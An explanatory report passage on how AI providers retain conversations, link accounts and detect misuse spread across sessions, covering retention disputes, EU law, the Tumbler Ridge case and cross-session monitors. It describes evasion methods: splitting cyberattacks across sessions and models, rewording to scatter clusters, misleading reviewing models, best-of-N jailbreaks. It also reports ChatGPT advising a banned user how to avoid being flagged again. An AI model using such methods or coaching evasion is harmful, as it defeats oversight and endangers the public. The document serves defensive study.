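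The number of requests may also be a poor guide. A beginner might send hundreds of prompts about ordinary technique, while a trained scientist might need help with a few hard problems and handle the rest without a model. The thousands of messages in the bird flu case included writing and data analysis that any biologist might request. The useful evidence could lie in a few of them, sent weeks apart.

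Safety blocks are of limited help in detecting misuse because they also catch harmless researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still restricting areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which still blocks most biology research tasks (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A scientist whose work triggered 20 blocks in July might have triggered three in September by doing the same work. A monitor that counts blocks over several months would have to correct for such changes, or a looser classifier could make it look as if a user had stopped.

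A long record full of gaps does not distinguish a weapons project from a doctoral thesis, because both involve repeated questions, failed experiments and quiet weeks. In Anthropic's five cases, some of the strongest grounds for suspicion lay outside the science. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that the company suspected each researcher of having government or military ties in a restricted country, or of deliberately hiding their location and identity. A lone amateur might show no such signs, and the provider would then have only the questions to judge by.

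## What AI companies keep now and what the law allows

A provider can review a user's old questions only if it has kept them, and how long it keeps them depends largely on how the user reached the model. It may keep a question for years in a consumer's chat history or for a month in a developer's logs, and it may not keep it at all if a bank's software sent it under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Providers and business customers argued over these differences for much of 2026. European law sets few exact retention periods, but it requires companies to justify the ones they choose.

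### Current retention periods

An API lets developers' own software send requests to a model. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Customers that OpenAI approves can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their content out of these logs, or ZDR, which also stops some features from saving responses. Under either option, uploaded files and saved conversations stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse.

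OpenAI can withdraw these options for particular models and customers after written notice. It reserves one variant, Safety Retention, for investigating or preventing severe risks. Under this variant, OpenAI may keep and read content that its classifiers flag, but it still does not retain the rest. If those classifiers judge one session at a time, Safety Retention would not keep the harmless-looking parts of a task split across sessions. Another variant, Private Retention, keeps content in encrypted logs that OpenAI's staff do not review unless the law requires it.

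According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company also deletes ordinary API content within 30 days for most of its models. It keeps content for at least 30 days for models it considers risky enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, for business customers as well as consumers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep flagged text for up to two years for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for those customers too. ZDR therefore covers only prompts and outputs that have not been flagged.

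Under its written policy, Anthropic now keeps fewer classification scores and more text than it used to. An earlier policy let it keep scores for seven years across all products, but applied the two-year rule for flagged text only to consumer and trial services. The current policy mentions the seven-year period only for flagged chats and applies the two-year rule to business customers too.

Applications that save a user's history often hold far more than any safety rule requires. Anthropic keeps consumer chats with Claude until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. It keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely unless the customer sets a shorter period. Someone who misuses Claude and never deletes their chats could therefore leave years of evidence in an ordinary account.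 If they deleted each conversation, the text would be gone within a month unless a classifier had flagged it.

The table shows Anthropic's and OpenAI's API rules as of late 2026. The entries for ChatGPT, Google and Microsoft come from the companies' 2025 documentation, and those rules may have changed since.

| Provider and customer | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Safety scores and classifier results |
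|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years de-identified if the user allows training | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Anthropic, standard API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a period | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
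| Anthropic, covered models | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Anthropic, older ZDR agreements | Not stored | Up to 2 years | Kept |
| OpenAI, standard API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store content until deleted | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 30 days in the same logs |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | Not in abuse logs, though features may store it | Suspected child abuse images only | May remain in the logs |
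| OpenAI, ZDR | Not stored by eligible features | Suspected child abuse images only | May remain in the logs |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | As under the customer's existing agreement | May be kept and read by staff; no period given | No separate period given |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT consumers (2025) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons | No separate period given |
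| Google, Gemini API (2025) | 55 days for abuse monitoring | No separate period given | No separate period given |
| Google, Gemini app (2025) | 18 months by default; users can change this | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen | No separate period given |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (2025) | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; approved customers can opt out | Within the same 30 days | No separate period given |

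Because flagged content is kept for so long, even a low rate of false flags can leave a provider storing many harmless conversations. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, keeps all of them for 30 days and keeps flagged ones for two years. If its classifiers wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions, it will eventually hold about 37 million sessions, and roughly a fifth of them will be harmless sessions flagged by mistake.

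### The 2026 dispute over 30 days

Anthropic began reviewing its rules before the models that prompted the dispute came out. On 29 March 2026, it finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In May, it announced a major project to change its practices for certain future models.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began keeping prompts and outputs from these "Mythos-class" models for 30 days on every platform. The change affected only organisations with ZDR, because Anthropic already stored other customers' conversations.

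Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justifies the 30-day rule with attacks that become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The others are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. These examples support keeping some records, but they don't explain why the period should be 30 days. Software can send hundreds of variations in minutes, so a monitor could catch best-of-N jailbreaking even if records were kept for a much shorter time.

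Anthropic promised that only a small group of approved reviewers could read stored conversations, that their tools would prevent copying, and that a tamper-proof log would record every access. At first it said it would keep data past 30 days only for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. In a later version of the policy, it replaced the first of these reasons with a flag from its automated systems, which requires no human judgement.

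In a mid-August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic admitted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and carried real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over many requests.

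Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that customers objected, some of them publicly on social media. Businesses told Anthropic that if they added a company to the list of those holding their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own trained staff to review any alert.

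OpenAI replied on 19 August, promising to keep offering ZDR with its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across sessions without letting OpenAI staff read the content. OpenAI argued that compulsory storage by a provider conflicts with many organisations' security duties and with their commitments to the people they serve. It also had a commercial reason for the promise, since it could win customers put off by Anthropic's rule.

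The two companies agreed that monitors need to look across sessions. They disagreed about who should hold the records and who could read them.

On 1 September, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which would let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. It said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic limited this option to customers' internal business applications and kept its real-time classifiers running.

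Anthropic gave up storage for those customers weeks after calling it essential, and twelve weeks before the first public version of EFS. It may have considered established companies using Claude internally a low risk, although an attacker with stolen credentials can use such a company's account. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pushback from businesses.

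The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. Anthropic still requires 30 days of records for its Mythos and Fable models, but the customer now holds them under its own encryption keys. According to Metz, automated software scans the records and Anthropic receives an alert without access to the conversation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the records are in the customer's storage.

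Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) notes that EFS does not cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic's API rules also let the company keep flagged content for two years under ZDR, and they do not clearly exempt EFS customers.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Prompts often contain this information, about both the user and other people, such as a patient or a colleague. Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

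A company that stores conversations to detect misuse will often rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis under the GDPR. It must first identify a real and lawful interest, such as preventing fraud or protecting networks, both of which are examples in the regulation's preamble. It must then show that the storage is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the rights of the people whose data it holds.

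Necessity is the hardest of these to prove for a fixed retention period covering every user. The known campaigns suggest that a month of records usually contains recognisable misuse, but they do not show that 20 days would be too few. EFS and Private Safety Processing also make it harder to argue that a provider must hold readable records itself. If detection works equally well when customers hold the records, a less intrusive method exists, but if it works less well, the provider has a stronger case for holding them.

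For business use, the duty often falls on the customer. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for most use of its API, which under GDPR means it handles personal data on the customer's behalf. A hospital that sends patient notes to Claude normally remains responsible for them and would have to justify the provider's 30-day retention to its patients and regulators. This helps explain why regulated companies objected so strongly.

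The EU Court of Justice has set stricter limits on what governments can require. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the court ruled that member states could not impose general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime.

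In *SpaceNet* (2022) the court rejected a German law even though it set shorter retention periods, requiring companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. The court reasoned that even a few weeks of such data can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships.

The court allows exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security. It also accepted retention aimed at particular groups or places, and orders to preserve specific records once an investigation has begun.

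These rulings concern laws that compel telecom companies to store data, so they do not forbid an AI company from choosing to keep data for 30 days. But a law requiring every AI company to keep every conversation would face the same objections, and stronger ones, because it would cover content. A rule that preserved only the records of suspicious accounts would be closer to what the court allows, if the grounds for suspicion were good.

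The EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing credit, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

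The six-month rule gives little support for storing chatbot conversations. It covers a general-purpose chatbot only if someone uses the chatbot for a high-risk purpose. Even then, the logs it requires are records of events that help people trace how the system operated, and they need not include full prompts and answers.

### A court order that stopped deletion

Courts can also override a company's retention period. On 13 May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The newspaper wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles.

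The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and to API customers without ZDR. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and Wang formally approved the change in October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and later logs from certain accounts the newspaper had identified.

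Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users whose conversations were included were not parties to the case. The preservation order did not affect customers with ZDR because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

### Privacy and safety

Nearly all the people whose conversations are stored have done nothing wrong. People tell a chatbot things they might not tell a friend, such as worries about an illness, a debt or a marriage, and they often mention others who never agreed to be mentioned.

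For some professions, storing conversations can itself cause harm. A lawyer must keep a client's defence confidential, and a journalist may have promised a source that nobody else will hold their name. Neither can meet these obligations by trusting a provider's staff not to read what is stored. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that legal privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect conversations and disclose them to the authorities.

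Stored records can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. The longer a company keeps its records, the more a leak can expose. A company with 10,000 conversations a day holds 300,000 if it keeps them for 30 days and 7.3 million if it keeps them for two years.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic. The incident involved access to models, not stored customer conversations, but it shows that even a careful company's internal controls can fail unnoticed for much of a 30-day period.

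Governments can demand what a company has kept. Anthropic acknowledges that legal requests may include content. A provider may intend to use records only for safety, but it cannot hold a court or a future government to that purpose. The danger is greatest for dissidents and for people whose medical choices are illegal where they live, and the surest protection is to delete the records.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* calls safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent concepts". It connects Anthropic's 30-day retention period with a White House framework for sharing frontier models with the government before release. That framework covers models, not customers' conversations, so it is weak evidence that officials will see stored prompts. The government's ordinary power to demand records is a better reason for concern.

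Some people will stop asking questions if they think someone may read them. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, and many of those readers were probably just curious. Storing chats may deter people less than state surveillance does, but typing a question to a chatbot reveals more than opening an article. A student may avoid asking how a virus spreads, and a person with violent thoughts may avoid asking for help.

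The safety argument also concerns people who never agreed to the risk. The organisations that lost data to the extortionist using Claude had no say in how Anthropic monitored its users, and neither would the victims of a biological weapon. Deleting every record immediately would protect harmless users' privacy, but investigators could not connect the parts of an attack or find everyone it had reached. Records can also protect customers, since unusual activity may be the first sign that someone has stolen their credentials.

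People may also need records when a provider wrongly accuses them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. A reviewer can judge an appeal more fairly with the conversation than with a score alone. This is a reason for keeping the records of people facing enforcement, but not everyone else's.

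For everyone else, the case for storing records depends on how much more misuse each extra day of records would reveal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for this. Even without that figure, the danger of a single undetected attack may justify some storage, particularly for models that could help someone cause mass casualties. That danger is a weaker reason to store records for the same period for every model and user.

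The compromise that ended the dispute mostly protects businesses. EFS requires a corporate setup with cloud storage, and OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for enterprise and API customers. OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to Axios. A bank can therefore keep its conversations under its own keys, but someone who asks a consumer app about a cancer diagnosis has to rely on the provider's promises.

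## Linking records across conversations, accounts and companies

A provider that has kept a month of conversations still has to work out which ones belong together. It can link them by identity, using evidence that one person or group is behind several accounts, or by content, using evidence that the requests serve the same purpose. Either method can miss parts of an operation or link unrelated people.

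### Joining accounts by identity

A provider can link accounts by identity, using the details customers reveal when they sign up, pay and connect. Two accounts may share a payment card, a device, a network address or a verified name. A shared card is usually stronger evidence than a shared network address, because a card usually belongs to one person or company, while thousands of students may reach the internet through one university address. A name that the provider has checked against an official document is good evidence of who opened an account, though someone else may be using the account.

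This kind of linking works best against operators who are careless or need many accounts at once. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic connect the accounts that were copying Claude's outputs. Linking accounts this way also doesn't require conversation text, so a provider can do it even for customers with zero data retention.

Network addresses are easy to disguise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* describes a group in Russia, where OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT, that used VPNs to make its traffic appear to come from another country. OpenAI still traced the group to Russia and banned its accounts in August 2026. The think tank's website contained clues that a VPN doesn't hide, such as an article that used the Russian word for traffic light when naming Germany's "traffic-light coalition".

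Identity evidence is also weak when several people use one account. A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, so hundreds of users may look like one customer to the provider. A company whose employees share a login creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If the provider adds up suspicious requests for each account, it may mistake many people's harmless curiosity for one person's project. Someone who misuses the model through several resellers will appear as a small part of the traffic from several unrelated customers.

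When someone uses stolen credentials, the name and payment details on the account are the victim's. The activist who switched between stolen API keys in spring 2026 would have looked like several legitimate businesses. A provider might notice a sudden change in an account's location, hours or type of work, but it would be relying on behaviour rather than identity details.

People can lose their accounts when a company wrongly links them to other accounts. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a Reddit user who complained that OpenAI had closed an account over a supposed link to one it had closed earlier. The user said OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. The complaint is unconfirmed, but such a mistake could happen when, for example, flatmates share a laptop.

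### A banned user's second account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content. She then used another account, which OpenAI did not find until after the attack.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the first account and human reviewers had examined it, but OpenAI decided that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. OpenAI had a system for identifying people who open new accounts after a ban, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary said the attacker had somehow got past that system, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded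 ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

The judge in the lawsuits that victims and their families have brought in California also said that the attacker created the second account after OpenAI removed the first, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had put any real obstacle to her opening a second account. AFP's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuits allege OpenAI tells people whose accounts it has shut down that they can open new ones. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, infers from O'Leary's letter that the second account used the attacker's real name. If so, OpenAI might have found it by comparing names. But many people share a name on a service with hundreds of millions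 of users, so OpenAI would also have needed something like a location or date of birth to narrow the search.

The messages on the second account may have been little help in detecting the attacker. Global News cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the attacker on that account how to avoid being flagged again. A monitor that checks one session at a time finds little in messages that a user has reworded to look harmless. A reviewer who knew about the ban might have read the same messages differently.

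The number of messages would not have alerted a monitor watching for rising activity either, because use fell in the months before the attack. In a court filing described in Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said use averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025, and about three a day from November. They added that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The earlier period includes months before and after the ban, so these figures may combine the two accounts, but use fell either way.

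Linking the accounts would have given OpenAI another chance to go to the police, but it had already passed one up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that an internal safety team recommended a referral in June 2025 and that company leaders overruled it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under its current rules, and promised better detection of people who return after a ban. The judge has ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December 2026, and the logs may show how much OpenAI could have learned from the second account.

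### Joining requests by content

A monitor that groups requests by content can link accounts that share no name, payment card or address. Brown and colleagues designed theirs for live traffic, so it has to assess each request before the model completes the work.

In an attack built for testing, an open-weight model split up hard cybersecurity exercises and gave the parts, disguised as ordinary engineering work, to a stronger commercial model in separate sessions. The open-weight model solved none of the exercises alone, but the two models together solved 36.7% to 40% of them. The commercial model never received the full plan, so a monitor on its traffic could observe only the parts.

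The cross-session monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A single-session monitor scores the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
2. Another model computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every cluster, or group of related past requests. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
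4. The system stores suspicious requests with their cluster, removes duplicates and sorts them by score.
5. The system adds up the highest scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the stored requests are suspicious in their own right, another language model reads the most suspicious ones together with the new request, then allows or refuses it.

The language model in the last step also reviews any request whose own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

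For example, suppose a cluster of requests triggers a review when its five highest scores total at least 2.5, and the system refuses a single request only if it scores at least 0.9. Five related requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.55, total 2.75, so they trigger a review even though the system wouldn't refuse any of them individually.

Brown and colleagues instruct the reviewing model to treat suspicious requests from different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, which suits attacks split across sessions. But students working on the same security exercise would also send similar requests from many accounts, so the reviewing model has to distinguish coursework from a coordinated attack.

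The design reduces computation by comparing each new request with clusters instead of with every past session. If there are N past sessions and each embedding contains d numbers, comparing a new request with all of them takes work proportional to d × N. Rebuilding the clusters from scratch for every request would take work proportional to d × N². With M clusters, comparing the request with their centres takes work proportional to d × M, plus a smaller amount (M log M) to rank the results.

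If a million past sessions form 2,000 clusters, a new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Another million sessions would not raise that number if they all fit into existing clusters. Users bring new kinds of work, so the number of clusters still grows, and the system merges overlapping ones to limit this. The language model in the last step takes a lot of compute, but it reviews only a small share of requests. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

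### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks at random points among harmless conversations with coding and web agents. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. They counted a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
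|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-session | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows show that ordinary users would face fewer wrongful refusals with the cross-session monitor. To catch 85% of attacks, the single-session monitor would wrongly refuse something in about 2,450 of 27,200 harmless conversations, while the cross-session monitor would do so in about 1,170.

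Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, though the figures in the table don't show this clearly. The gap in attacks caught is 6 to 12 percentage points at ten to one and about 11 points at a hundred to one, but the false positive rates differ between the two conditions. If a hundred sessions in a million are misuse, there are about 10,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one. The experiment gives no evidence of how much advantage would remain at that ratio.

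The cross-session monitor also limited how far attacks got. At a hundred to one, Brown and colleagues counted the turns an attacker took before the monitor flagged a harmful one. The 99th percentile was 25.4 turns with the cross-session monitor and 37.2 with the single-session monitor. They counted each missed attack at its full length, and at these settings the monitors missed 15% and 32% of attacks respectively. The gap may therefore partly reflect the length of the missed attacks, not how quickly the monitors caught the others.

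These delays are measured in turns. An agent could take 25 turns in a few minutes, while a person who asked one question a week would need almost six months. The test did not include the time between turns, so it doesn't show how long a provider would have to keep a cluster's suspicious requests to catch a slow attack.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspiciousness scores and cluster assignments, which gave them far more information than a real attacker would normally have.

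Brown and colleagues found two weaknesses in their monitor. Changes in wording could scatter the parts of one attack over neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster collected enough evidence for a timely review. They responded by checking each request against a set of related clusters instead of just one. The monitor also kept ambiguous requests for too long, which raised false positives. They reduced this problem by removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious items. A provider that wants a longer observation window would face the same problem, because the monitor would collect more harmless requests that look slightly odd.

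The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false information, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People developing a jailbreak tend to try variations of it, which end up in the same cluster even if the attacker changes accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, more text helped at first but soon stopped making a difference.

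Brown and colleagues say that, even after these improvements, an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts or has a strong jailbreak can still complete some tasks.

### Linking requests with no identity at all

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *TwinGate* that a provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. They argue that attackers can easily spread their work over many accounts and network addresses, so they built a monitor that relies entirely on content.

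Ordinary embeddings are bad at linking the parts of one harmful project, because the parts may have little in common on the surface. A forger's questions about paper and shipping would be far apart in the embedding space. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an embedding model on thousands of harmful goals that other models had broken into parts. The training moved the parts of each goal close to each other and to a statement of the whole goal, and moved harmless requests away from them. It did not pull related harmless requests together, because tight groups of ordinary requests would have resembled attacks.

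When a request arrives, TwinGate checks whether it closely repeats an earlier one. If so, TwinGate reuses its earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question isn't flagged. Otherwise, it uses the trained model to check whether the request lies close to any earlier request, and blocks it if so.

The first part of an attack gets through because there is nothing to match it with. TwinGate made its first block at request 2.65 on average, by which point an attacker had received fewer than two answers. When Sun and colleagues required three matching requests before a block, the share of harmful goals caught fell from 77% to 51%.

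In the main test, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Brown and colleagues counted false positives per conversation, while this rate is per request, which makes TwinGate look better by comparison. If a harmless conversation contains ten requests, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 2% of such conversations will contain at least one wrong block, which is close to the rates in the table above.

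The tests also used different material. Sun and colleagues split harmful goals from standard safety tests into short questions, whereas Brown and colleagues used agents working through security exercises. The results therefore don't show which monitor is better.

TwinGate uses small models to reduce computation, but it compares each request with every record in its memory. In speed tests at 1,000 requests a second, one chip with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about six million past requests before responses slowed sharply. At that rate, it would reach that limit in about 100 minutes. TwinGate then makes room by merging similar old records instead of deleting them.

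Sun and colleagues tested this with the parts of each attack spaced as far apart as possible in the traffic. Detection held up well when the memory had room for a quarter of all requests, but was noticeably worse at 15% and much worse at 10%. A month of traffic at 1,000 requests a second is about 2.6 billion requests, and storing a quarter of them would take more than a hundred such chips for each of TwinGate's two databases. A large provider could afford this, but the researchers did not test detection near that scale.

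A system without account data can block a request but can't identify whom to ban. Providers usually have some information about their customers, so they can combine content matching with account data. A content match could pick out twenty accounts for a closer look, and a shared payment card or device could then confirm that some of them belong together.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Someone misusing AI can also divide the work among several companies. In the fake think tank case, OpenAI's models wrote the social media posts that promoted the website but not the articles on it. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI sampled 36 of the articles and that the operators had copied 34 of them from real academics. OpenAI could examine the articles because they were public, but it could not have examined work done in another provider's private conversations.

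The main formal channel between providers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that every member signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Threat information can include potential attackers and technical traces of their activity. The terms in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allow members to use what they receive to build profiles of attackers, but only for safety and security.

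The agreement concentrates on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and defines threats as attempts to break into models or manipulate them. It would probably cover a warning about a group that splits up a cyberattack, but probably not one about a dating fraud or a banned user with violent fantasies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories. Its specific examples are security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gives no case in which one company's warning led another company to a particular account. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said that the details of how companies implement and use the agreement were unclear.

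Companies also warn each other directly, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan propaganda case. The Forum has helped alert researchers at other member companies to the findings in OpenAI's threat reports.

Companies can easily share an email address and search for it, but a misuser can quickly get a new one. A cluster of related requests may reveal more, but it is harder to share. One company's embeddings are useless to another unless both use the same embedding model. Otherwise, the companies would have to share either a description of the pattern or the text itself, which may contain customers' private information.

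Legal risks make companies cautious about sharing information. Competitors that exchange information about customers risk being accused of agreeing on whom to serve. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to file a formal incident report.

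AI companies already face antitrust litigation. In November 2026, a federal judge in California refused to separate SpaceXAI from a proposed class action over collaboration between leading AI platforms (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even if the case doesn't involve threat sharing, it gives company lawyers a reason to be careful.

Privacy law is a further obstacle. Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for giving a competitor a customer's name or messages. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some communications services may disclose the contents of messages. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. That leaves the question open for other cases, so companies still cannot be sure whether the act restricts them from sharing conversation text.

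The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership. A wider network would leave misusers fewer services to move to, but it could also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a harmless user to a banned group and passes on the name, that person could lose access to several services at once. The other providers might never see the conversation behind the warning, so they couldn't check whether the warning was right when the user appeals.

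## Adding up weak signals over time

Once a provider has linked a series of requests, it needs to judge how suspicious they are together. Statisticians developed methods for this kind of problem in the 1940s and 1950s, largely to inspect factory goods. These methods give each observation a weight, add up the weights and raise an alarm when the total is high enough.

### What one request is worth

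The weight of a request depends on who tends to make it. Its likelihood ratio compares two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = (probability that a misuser makes the request) ÷ (probability that an ordinary user makes it)

If 2% of misusers' requests and 1% of ordinary users' requests concern a certain topic, a request on that topic has a likelihood ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 points towards an ordinary user.

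To find out how likely misuse is, the provider also needs the base rate, expressed as odds:

odds after the request = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Axelsson (2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, so it raises the odds of disease from about 1:10,000 to about 1:100. A patient who tests positive is still almost certainly healthy.

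### Adding the evidence

Suppose that requests are independent. This means that for any one type of user, making one request doesn't change the chance of making another. The provider can then multiply their ratios. Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) = ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ

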